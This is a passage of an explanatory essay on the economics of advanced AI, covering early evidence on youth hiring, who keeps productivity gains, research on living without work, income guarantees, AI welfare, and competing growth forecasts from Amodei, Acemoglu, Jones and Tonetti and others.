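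From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (89 jobs for every 110). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment grew.

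Employers had mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them, and base pay had not adjusted. Employment fell most where people used AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they used it mainly to help with their work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't say that AI caused all this. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. Remote work may also be a cause, since it makes employers less keen to hire beginners, according to research described in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026). The American gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for remote work, but remote work may still play a part in other countries.

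French data show a similar slowdown in hiring. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year. But young people also left these jobs less often. The number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed.

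In *Generative AI*, the Banque de France's October 2026 summary of this research, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. When there are few vacancies elsewhere, workers stay in their jobs, which leaves their employers with fewer vacancies to fill. Young people in France who have jobs may therefore be fairly secure, while those looking for work have a harder time.

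Other evidence suggests AI has played a smaller role. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports on a study by Statistics Canada. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but firms that had adopted chatbots were not driving it. This weakens the case that AI caused the decline but doesn't rule it out. A firm that hasn't adopted chatbots can still stop hiring because it expects AI to reduce the number of people it needs, or because it is losing customers to a rival that uses AI. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI could do much of what it can do now.

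AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, though nobody has measured by how much. If so, part of the reason is that beginners used to do the dull work. A trainee accountant checked invoices both because someone had to and because it taught her the trade. Senior accountants may be glad to give that work to a machine, but trainees needed it to get their first job.

### Who keeps the gain

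Suppose ten clerks each work 40 hours a week and together settle 400 insurance claims. New software halves the time each claim takes, which frees 200 hours a week. The company could use those hours in several ways.

| Use of the saved time | What happens | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure | Each clerk works 20 hours for the same weekly pay | The clerks |
| Higher pay | They settle 800 claims and share the extra income | The clerks |
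| More output | They settle 800 claims for the same pay | The owners |
| Lower prices | The company charges less for each claim | Customers |
| Dismissal | Five clerks settle the 400 claims | The owners, while five clerks lose their pay |

Demand limits the choice. The number of car crashes won't double just because claims cost less to settle, so this company will probably cut hours or jobs unless it can win business from its rivals. If the ten workers were software developers, customers might order more than twice as many programs at half the price, and the firm would need more staff.

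If rival companies all buy the same software, competition gives each a reason to cut prices and pass the savings on to customers. Genre and Parpais (2026), of the Banque de France, surveyed about 7,000 French firms early that year, and 31 per cent of those using generative AI had already seen productivity gains. Over the next three years, firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their prices. If they are right and wages don't rise either, most of the benefit will go to the firms' owners or to the companies that sell them AI.

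Workers get more of the gains from automation when they have bargaining power, meaning that their employer would suffer if they refused its terms. In 1960 the dockers' union on the American Pacific coast agreed to let employers bring in machines for some of the heaviest work in the ports. In exchange, the employers promised not to lay off fully registered dockers and paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The union won these terms because a strike would have closed the ports. Newer dockers who were not fully registered did not share in the fund.

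Newcomers are usually in the weakest position because they have no job yet and so can't strike. An employer who wants to avoid a dispute can keep its current staff and stop hiring, which fits both what happened in German manufacturing and the pattern in American payroll data. The staff may be happy with that arrangement, but a survey of them would miss the people who were never hired.

Individual workers can sometimes keep the time they save by not mentioning it, at least until a manager notices how quickly the work now gets done. AI may also weaken the bargaining position of experienced staff. The support agents who gained most from the AI assistant were beginners, and an employer who can bring beginners up to standard quickly has less reason to pay extra for experience.

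Earlier experience with robots was similarly mixed. In the research that Nikolova and colleagues reviewed, robots raised average hourly wages in the Netherlands, but wages tended to fall for manual workers, people with less education and those in routine jobs. Average wages can therefore rise even when the workers whose tasks were automated earn less.

### When a machine can do the whole job

All these technologies left work that only people could do, such as loading the washing machine or checking the chatbot's answer. The remaining work tends to protect wages. If software does nine-tenths of the work on an insurance claim, the last tenth limits how many claims the company can settle, so a clerk who can do it may be worth more than before. Once software does the last tenth too, the company has no reason to pay her more than the software costs to run. Rising employment among experienced workers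 who use AI as a helper is therefore poor evidence of what will happen to them under advanced AI.

Workers who lost out to earlier automation could also find other kinds of work. Young Germans found jobs in services because industrial robots could not do work such as waiting tables or teaching. Advanced AI might leave few occupations of that kind. If almost everyone were exposed to it, its effects would also be harder to measure, because most of these studies compare exposed workers with less exposed ones.

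DG Trésor, the French treasury, concludes that researchers cannot yet determine the total effect of even current AI systems on employment, because firms have made only modest use of them and too little time has passed. It adds that some employers blame AI for job cuts they are making for other reasons.

The poor record on free time may be just as unreliable a guide. The washing machine left people to sort, hang, iron and fold, so when they washed ten times as much laundry, that work filled the hours the machine had saved. A robot that took dirty clothes from the basket and put them away clean would free those hours however much the family washed.

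## Would people live well if they no longer had to work?

Advanced AI could free people from paid work altogether, but many doubt that this would make them better off. In a recent American poll, 67 per cent said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people who live without ordinary jobs. Yet few people would say that pensioners' lives lack dignity, though most pensioners have no job.

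### The case for giving up jobs

*Automation and Utopia* (Danaher, 2019) argues that a world without work could be a kind of utopia. John Danaher, who teaches law at the University of Galway, objects to paid employment but not to effort. Someone who restores an old boat at weekends may work harder than she does at the office, but she can stop whenever she likes.

Danaher's complaint covers pleasant jobs as well as bad ones. Employers have power over how people dress, what they say in public and when they see their children. Work also takes up the best hours of the day, and people spend many of the others commuting or recovering. Individuals can do little about this, because someone who refuses to answer email at night may lose a promotion to a colleague who answers it. Danaher therefore thinks automating jobs is more promising than reforming them.

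Danaher is less optimistic about automation outside work. If AI did all the science and solved social problems, it would also take over much of what people might have done with their freedom. He considers whether people could merge with machines to keep up, but prefers that they stop competing and turn to games and virtual worlds. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, uses a club instead of carrying the ball to the hole because the difficulty is the point of the game, and that would remain true if robots played better.

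### What a job provides besides money

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, the philosophers Gheaus and Herzog name four things people get from a job besides pay. These are excellence (becoming good at something difficult), social contribution (doing something useful for others), community (working on a shared project with people who treat one another more or less as equals), and social recognition (other people's respect).

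A job can provide some of these without the others. A gravedigger who works alone can see that her work is necessary but gets little respect for it. Before the crash of 2008, some people in finance had skill, colleagues and status while doing work that was useless or harmful.

Money can't buy these goods. A rich person can hire a pianist but can't buy the ability to play well. These goods are also hard to get outside a job, mainly because jobs take up so much time. A parent who works full-time, for example, is unlikely to master the piano in the evenings. Gheaus and Herzog conclude that a labour market is unjust if it leaves people unable to get these goods either at work or elsewhere.

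This argument defends good jobs in a society where most people need one. Gheaus and Herzog accept that much shorter hours would weaken their case, and that a basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) would weaken it further. People with money and time could look for excellence and community wherever they liked. So Gheaus and Herzog disagree with Danaher less than they seem to.

Three of the four goods could probably survive advanced AI. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still study chess and admire those who play it well. People can also find community in choirs and football clubs without being paid. Contribution is harder to replace. A later paper, *Good Work*, criticises Gheaus and Herzog for underrating it and argues that, in most cases, people will want work only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. Someone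 who cooks for a homeless shelter wants the residents to eat well. If a machine could feed them better, she might keep cooking because she enjoys the company, but she would know that the residents no longer needed her to cook.

### The hard work that is left

Machines are unlikely to take over all unpleasant work at once, and somebody will have to do the rest. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer asked who should do the dangerous, exhausting and dirty work that a society can't abolish. Such work usually goes to people with little power, who then get little respect because they do it.

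Walzer thought that citizens should share some of this work, as members of Israeli kibbutzim did when they took turns in the communal kitchen. Where sharing was impractical, he thought the people who did the work should have better pay, more control over it and more honour. He admired a company of San Francisco refuse collectors who owned the business together and took pride in it. But he didn't think he had a complete solution. Mining is harder to share than washing up, because it takes training and an untrained miner endangers the others.

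Automation could make dirty work easier to share. Suppose a town of 10,000 adults has 40,000 hours of it a week, or four hours each. If machines did nine-tenths, each adult would have 24 minutes a week left to do, which a rota could handle. The town could instead leave the remaining 4,000 hours to 100 full-time cleaners, who would do the work everyone else had escaped. Their bargaining position would depend on whether they had another income. If they could afford to refuse, the town would have to offer them better terms or start a rota.

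### When nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would be left for people to do if humanity avoided catastrophe, governed itself well and developed technology about as far as it could go.

Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, nobody needs to work for a living, but people still have reasons to do other things. They exercise to stay healthy, study to learn and look after their children because the children need them. Under deep redundancy, these reasons disappear too, because a drug keeps people fit without exercise, a device gives them knowledge without study, and robots care for children better than any parent. A retired teacher today is redundant only in the shallow sense, since her garden still needs weeding and her grandchildren still want help with their homework.

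Boredom would be easy to cure in such a world, because people could alter their own moods directly. That leaves the harder question of whether a life can be good if nothing in it depends on what the person does, however pleasant it feels. Bostrom offers five replies, each adding something to the last:

| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Pleasure | People feel well all the time, which is worth a great deal in itself |
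| Richer experience | They take pleasure in beauty, understanding or love, so they are more than merely content |
| Activity for its own sake | They dance or paint because they like doing it |
| Artificial purpose | They adopt goals that require their own effort, as in a game |
| Ties to other people and traditions | They keep a promise or honour an ancestor, which a machine can't do for them |

The last reply best answers the worry about contribution, because some things lose their value if somebody else does them. A daughter who promised to visit her father hasn't kept her promise if she sends a robot, even one that is better company. As long as people care about one another's attention, they can be useful to each other in ways no technology can replace.

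Artificial purpose works well for some people and activities. Mountaineers, for example, climb peaks they could reach by helicopter. It works less well for someone who joined a lifeboat crew to save lives and would find no satisfaction in staged rescues. Bostrom's remedies therefore make it plausible that many people could live well under deep redundancy, but those who most want to be needed would lose something real.

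People might also lose their say in how society is run. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently and considered this much better than his worst fear, that everyone would die. Teslo objects that even optimistic visions like this leave little room for people to govern themselves. Losing control permanently could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone were comfortable.

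### A more modest utopia

Stephen Cave (2026), a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Principles for a New Utopianism* that averting an apocalypse is not enough and that people must decide which changes they want from AI. He draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century to propose a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope", in which people keep imagining better societies but do so more carefully. The essay appeared with the DeepMind Institute, a platform for debate about AI whose launch Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. The institute's essays give their authors' views rather than Google's.

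Twentieth-century attempts to remake society give strong reasons for humility. Stalin's collective farms and Mao's Great Leap Forward were both supposed to bring plenty, but they led to famines that killed millions. Officials who reported failing harvests risked punishment, so the planners kept taking grain from people who were starving. Karl Popper argued in 1945 that any attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint carries this danger. When everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change did the harm, and leaders who are sure of the goal treat complaints as sabotage. He recommended removing specific evils one at a time and observing the results.

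By that standard, ending drudgery is a fairly safe aim. People already agree that cleaning sewers by hand is bad, and they can see whether a machine has improved the work. Moving everyone into virtual worlds would be much closer to a blueprint. Cave says he is interested in how AI can help establish the conditions for flourishing. A society could provide money, time and safety without deciding whether its members should spend their days on games, prayer or paid work.

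### What happens to people without jobs

Losing a job is usually bad for people. In 2009 the psychologists Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined 237 studies that compared people at one point in time with 87 that followed them over time. On average, 34 per cent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of those in work. This is partly because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose jobs, but studies of factory closures, in which everyone loses a job regardless of health, also find harm. Chan and colleagues write that lost income explains only part of the harm, which grows the longer people are out of work.

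Unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives as a whole than people with jobs, but their mood from hour to hour is often not much worse, partly because many people don't enjoy being at work. They seem to suffer more from what being unemployed means to them than from how they spend the day.

Retirement supports this explanation. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and routine stay the same. A jobless man who becomes a pensioner can stop seeing his late mornings and dog walks as signs that he has failed to find work, because pensioners aren't expected to have jobs. Retired people are generally content if they chose to stop working, though their memory and reasoning may decline faster and some lose a sense of purpose. Volunteering and other activities reduce both problems.

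Choice matters in the other groups too. Most lottery winners keep working, even after large wins, so jobs must give many people something besides money. Spouses who live on a partner's income tend to do well if they prefer that arrangement, but they may find it hard to leave an unhappy marriage. In most Gulf states, governments employed more than 60 per cent of working citizens in 2001, and up to 90 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. These well-paid jobs can keep wellbeing high, but they leave people dependent on the state and unwilling to accept ordinary wages.

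### Shorter weeks and unconditional cash

People may be able to get the psychological benefits of paid work from far fewer hours than most now work. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) followed 71,113 people of working age in the UK between 2009 and 2018. When people without a job started working for up to eight hours a week, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30 per cent, and working longer brought no clear further gain. The study was observational, and people who can take a small job may already be getting better. Still, a one-day week is shorter than the one Keynes forecast, and it would let many people share whatever work remained.

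Trials of a four-day week also look encouraging. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues (2025) studied 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries that cut hours for six months without cutting pay. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and mental health improved, while employees at 12 comparison companies showed no such change. Employees whose hours fell the most improved the most. But the companies had volunteered, and their staff knew what the trial was meant to show. Having a longer weekend is also very different from having no job.

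Cash experiments are a better test of whether people stop working when they don't have to. In the largest American one, OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found that the larger payment led people to work one to two hours less a week, and they spent most of the extra time on leisure. Stress and mental health improved in the first year, but this had faded by the second.

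Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, whether or not they found a job. They worked slightly more than a control group, and in a survey they rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group. Fewer than a third of recipients answered the survey, and an even smaller share of the control group did, so the difference in satisfaction may partly reflect who replied.

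In rural Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about 75 US cents a day for 12 years. After about two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found that people were working no less overall, though many had left wage jobs to run their own small businesses. The cash gave these people a chance to do more useful work, but the experiment can't show what they would do if machines had already done all of it.

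Regular payments seem to make most people a little freer without making them idle. The lasting effects on happiness are uncertain and probably modest in rich countries.

### Why none of this settles the matter

Nobody has yet studied a society in which people are secure and their work is unnecessary. People who received cash payments in Texas still had employers who wanted them, and they knew the payments would end after three years. Pensioners live on the work of younger people and can look back on their own careers. Lottery winners who keep their jobs have colleagues to talk to because those colleagues still need to work.

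The closest case to a whole community without work is Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda and other researchers found that people there had far more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, walked more slowly and lost track of time. But they were also poor and wanted their jobs back, so Marienthal is good evidence about mass unemployment but not about how people would live if they had plenty without working.

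If nobody had a job, being without one might carry no shame. The economist Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployment hurt people less when more of the people around them were also unemployed. But current studies may miss a harm that would appear only if nobody's work were needed. An unemployed nurse can still hope that a hospital will need her, but under advanced AI she might be right to give up that hope.

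The transition could be worse than life once nobody has to work. Chan and colleagues expect people to keep believing for some time that they ought to work, especially if AI replaces some workers while others keep their jobs. A translator who lost her job to AI while her neighbours kept theirs would probably feel much like any other unemployed person, even on a generous income.

### An income without wages

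All these hopes depend on people having a secure income other than wages. Chan and colleagues call payments alone "highly insufficient" for wellbeing, but without them people would have little freedom to choose how to spend their time.

The simplest proposal is a universal basic income. Paying each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, just over a tenth of national income and more than three-fifths of what the federal government raised in 2025. If AI doubled the size of the economy, the same payments would take half as large a share of national income. But most federal revenue comes from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls, so a government that expected wages to disappear would need to tax profits, land or consumption instead.

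A negative income tax pays the most to people who earn nothing and withdraws the money gradually as they earn more. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50 per cent, someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone earning $10,000 gets $7,000 and someone earning $24,000 gets nothing. It costs less than a basic income while many people still have wages. If almost nobody earned anything, almost everyone would get the full guarantee and the two schemes would be nearly the same.

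*Economic Policy for AGI*, a research paper from Google DeepMind, compares 24 measures and favours a negative income tax supported by targeted industrial policy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for what this reference calls advanced AI.) It considers scenarios from mild disruption to an economy without human labour, but automated agents did the scoring, so the results can't replace trials with people. In an essay with the same title, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess 11 policies and consider their effects on people's agency as well as their welfare.

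Another approach is to give people capital, either as shares of their own or through a public fund. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. Such a fund would need $300,000 per adult, or $81 trillion, to pay every American adult $12,000 a year from a 4 per cent return. That is nearly half the net worth of all American households in 2025, so the fund would have to grow along with the AI economy or take over a large part of existing wealth.

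Governments could also provide free housing, transport and care, or guarantee everyone a paid job. A guaranteed job might preserve routine and company, and there would be useful work for a while. Once machines could do everything better, many workers would know that their jobs existed only for their own benefit.

Security is harder to provide than money. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend roughly in half when oil revenue fell. The Pacific dockers won their guaranteed earnings because they could close the ports, but people who live on payments have no work to withhold and would have to rely on votes, courts and whatever property they owned. People in countries that own little of the AI industry would have even less power, since they can't vote in the countries that tax it.

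### If the machines have interests

Aristotle and Wilde imagined machines replacing slaves, but this solves the moral problem of slavery only if nothing can be bad for the machines. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious, or have interests of their own, in the near future. If so, giving them drudgery could shift suffering from people to machines, where it would be harder to see, and perhaps multiply it, since developers can run millions of copies. Designers might make systems that enjoy cleaning toilets, but few people would think that enjoyment justified breeding humans to be servants. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that people should avoid the problem by building only machines to which they owe nothing. That is sensible advice for a floor-cleaning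 robot, which needs no inner life to do its job, but it is harder to follow for advanced AI. Nobody knows which abilities, if any, bring consciousness, and a system trained on human writing may describe feelings whether or not it has any.

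## How large could the gains in welfare be?

A secure income for everyone would be much easier to provide if AI made economies grow several times faster, but forecasts of growth differ widely. Dario Amodei forecasts 10 to 20 per cent a year, while Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimates 0.5 per cent in total over a decade, according to a summary of a talk by the economist Nick Bloom (Princeton, 2026). Claims about health are just as ambitious but are supported by fewer calculations.

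### Decades of biology in a few years

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a huge number of AI systems that can each do an expert's work, only faster. He asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and researchers with good ideas still have to wait for cells to grow.

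Amodei's case for large gains starts from how biology has advanced. He thinks more than half of all progress in the field comes from major discoveries, often new ways to measure or alter living things, that are made about once a year. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck, and many could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei expects AI to work as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and directs laboratory robots as well as analysing data. He guesses that such systems could make major discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years.

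He doubts that they could fit a century of progress into one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. If a medicine needs four years of laboratory research and six years of trials, making the research ten times faster only cuts the total from 10 years to 6.4. The larger gain would come from developing many more medicines at once.

Clinical trials might also get shorter. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect any benefit. Testing a drug that works three times as well takes about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, but it would take much longer to show that a treatment adds 20 years to people's lives. Amodei hopes better laboratory models will predict such effects, though researchers would first have to check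 the models against results in people.

He suggests that lifespans could double to about 150 years, just as life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. Much of that gain came from saving babies and children, which rich countries can't repeat. Curing the diseases of old age one by one adds less. US government statisticians calculated from deaths around 2000 that eliminating cancer would raise American life expectancy by only about three years, because many of the people saved would soon die of something else. Very long lives would require slowing ageing itself. Bostrom estimates that life expectancy would be about 1,400 years if people kept a healthy young adult's risk of death, but no experiment has come close to showing that this is possible.

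Amodei says his predictions are not based on a rigorous method. CRISPR is also a selective example, since a successful idea looks overdue in hindsight and nobody counts the equally promising ones that failed. His argument makes a large acceleration plausible, but the factor of ten is a guess.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

Acemoglu estimates the gain in total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes over by the average saving on each task.

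In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 working paper, Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks and that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Early experiments with chatbots suggested a saving of 27 per cent on labour, which accounts for about 57 per cent of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 15.4 per cent. The gain over ten years is then 0.046 × 0.154, or 0.71 per cent. He lowered this to about 0.55 per cent because the experiments had used tasks that were fairly easy to learn. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu was still predicting roughly that figure in June 2026.

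The result depends on the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula but expect a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. If AI could affect half of all tasks, firms automated half of those, and the saving on labour were 40 per cent, the gain would be 5.7 per cent over the decade. AI has improved so much since the chatbot experiments that Acemoglu's inputs now look too low.

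The formula is an approximation for small savings on existing tasks, and it leaves out new products and faster research, so better inputs would not make it suitable for advanced AI.

### Why growth might explode

An economy today can build more machines but not more workers, and a tenth bulldozer is of little use on a site with nine drivers. If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, the number of workers would no longer limit growth. A stock of robots and data centres that doubled every three years would grow by 26 per cent a year.

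Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economic models of this scenario and conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect that growth could rise towards the historical growth rate of computing hardware, 20 to 30 per cent a year, assuming there is enough energy.

Economists call growth explosive when the growth rate keeps rising. AI that improves AI could make growth explosive, but each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Progress accelerates if each round of research produces a gain 1.2 times as large as the previous one, but fades if each gain is only 0.8 times as large.

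Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add that extra output funds extra research, which strengthens the loop. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which output in the model becomes infinite. Growiec and Prettner point out that infinite output is physically impossible, so in practice growth would be extremely fast until something ran out.

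Even with abundant intelligence, other constraints might slow research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that a thousand researchers can't always do in a day what one would do in a thousand days, because some experiments depend on the results of others. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress slows if the set of research tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, however fast AI does the rest.

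### The dispute over weak links

A weak link is an essential task that stays slow and holds back everything that depends on it. If architects could design houses instantly, builders would still have to lay the bricks.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) consider how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. The increase depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one thing can make up for less of another. The elasticity is zero for wheels and engines, because extra wheels can't replace a missing engine. If the automated tasks account for a share *s* of gross domestic product (GDP), output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*)) to the power σ/(1 − σ).

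| σ | GDP gain from automating software (2% of GDP) | GDP gain from automating cognitive labour (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3, which implies that infinitely productive cognitive labour would raise GDP by less than a fifth. That estimate is probably too low even if 0.3 is right, because the calculation holds the output of other tasks at its present level. Accountants and programmers who no longer had office work could help build houses or care for patients.

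Their fuller model lets machines improve and spread over time. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than at a constant growth rate. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

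History supports the idea that automating new tasks raises productivity. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth since then, however much the existing machines improved. But the calculation relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines did in each period, a measurement they call "heroic".

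Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, accepts much of this reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces much of the disagreement to weak links. Economists usually picture technology that leaves some essential work to people, as every technology so far has done, while AI developers picture a system that can do that work too.

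Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring a renovated building, comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, and running a kindergarten class. Better robots might do the rewiring. Families may still want people to do the other two, but it's less clear that this would hold back everything else. A missing part can stop a production line, but a family that struggles to find a nurse still benefits from cheap food and electricity.

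Checking what AI has done may be the hardest weak link to remove. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99 per cent of the work, the 1 per cent that is human oversight will limit growth. Society could remove this limit by letting AI act unchecked, but it would then lose one of its main protections against a dangerous system.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make the dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker has to break only one link, while almost all of an economy's links must improve before growth takes off. Someone could use AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI has made anyone much richer.

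### Forecasts in 2026

Economists disagree about whether AI has affected national growth yet. According to Fortune (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson calculated that American productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent over the past decade, and thinks the gains from AI are beginning to show. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, find only small effects so far and attribute the rise mainly to causes that predate generative AI. Their explanation is more convincing for now, since most firms either don't use AI or don't use it intensively. Bloom's survey of 6,000 executives also found little effect over the past three years, though the executives expect AI to double productivity growth over the next three.

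*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 per cent a year, slightly above official projections.

The survey also described a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14 per cent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If it happened, they expected growth of 3.5 per cent in 2050, with an 80 per cent chance of growth between 1 and 7 per cent. AI has advanced quickly since they answered, so 14 per cent may now be too low. But even if they were certain of the rapid scenario, their answers would imply growth of only about 3.5 per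 cent.

Some of them also allowed for war, unrest or an existential catastrophe, so the figure understates what they think AI would add if all went well. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are more optimistic. They expect an explosion in what AI can do, but consider growth above 10 per cent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They find 4 to 5 per cent more reasonable, which would still be very fast for a rich country.

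### What extra income is worth

Economists often assume that utility, their measure of welfare, is logarithmic in income, which means that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare. Going from $2,000 a year to $4,000 is then worth as much as going from $75,000 to $150,000. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found some evidence for this in 2013, when they showed that satisfaction with life rises by about the same amount with each doubling of income, among rich people as well as poor ones. But people compare themselves with their neighbours, so a rise in income that everybody shares may increase satisfaction less than this finding suggests.

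| Yearly growth in income per person | Income after 25 years | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 times as high | 0.7 |
| 4% | 2.7 times | 1.4 |
| 10% | 11 times | 3.4 |
| 30% | 706 times | 9.5 |

With logarithmic utility, the last column measures the gain in welfare. People whose incomes grow by 30 per cent a year end up about 65 times as rich as those whose incomes grow by 10 per cent, but their welfare rises less than three times as much.

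The gain may be smaller still. Economists measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value by the curvature of utility, γ. Utility is logarithmic when γ is 1 and has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If γ is 2, doubling a person's income takes her halfway from her present welfare to the ceiling, so all later growth together adds less than the first doubling. Multiplying her present income by 50 takes her 98 per cent of the way.

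If utility is logarithmic in income, doubling a poor person's income adds as much welfare as doubling a rich person's, and it costs far less. Amodei puts GDP per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Doubling the incomes of a billion people would cost $2 trillion a year at the first level and $75 trillion at the second. The world could afford the $2 trillion without advanced AI, since it is only about 2 per cent of yearly world output. Amodei is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can speed up biology, partly because of corruption and weak institutions.

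Rapid growth could even reduce welfare if most people's wages fell, which Trammell and Korinek consider possible. Suppose nine workers earn $50,000 each and an owner earns $550,000. AI then doubles their combined income to $2 million but halves the workers' wages, leaving the owner with $1,775,000. If utility is logarithmic, halving one person's income cancels out the benefit of doubling another's. Total welfare therefore falls, because the owner gains only about 1.7 doublings while nine workers each lose one.

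Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way, since a rich person can enjoy another healthy year as much as the last one. This is why the economist Charles Jones found that people would accept far more extinction risk for lower mortality than for higher incomes alone, as Gilson (2024) reports in *At What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*

### Benefits that researchers have measured

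Breast screening has some of the best evidence of any medical use of AI. In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

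Finding a cancer earlier helps a woman only if treatment then works better. Some tumours would never have harmed her, and others are deadly whenever doctors find them. Researchers will have to follow the women for years to learn whether fewer die. Interim results showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, which may be the more immediate benefit in countries short of radiologists.

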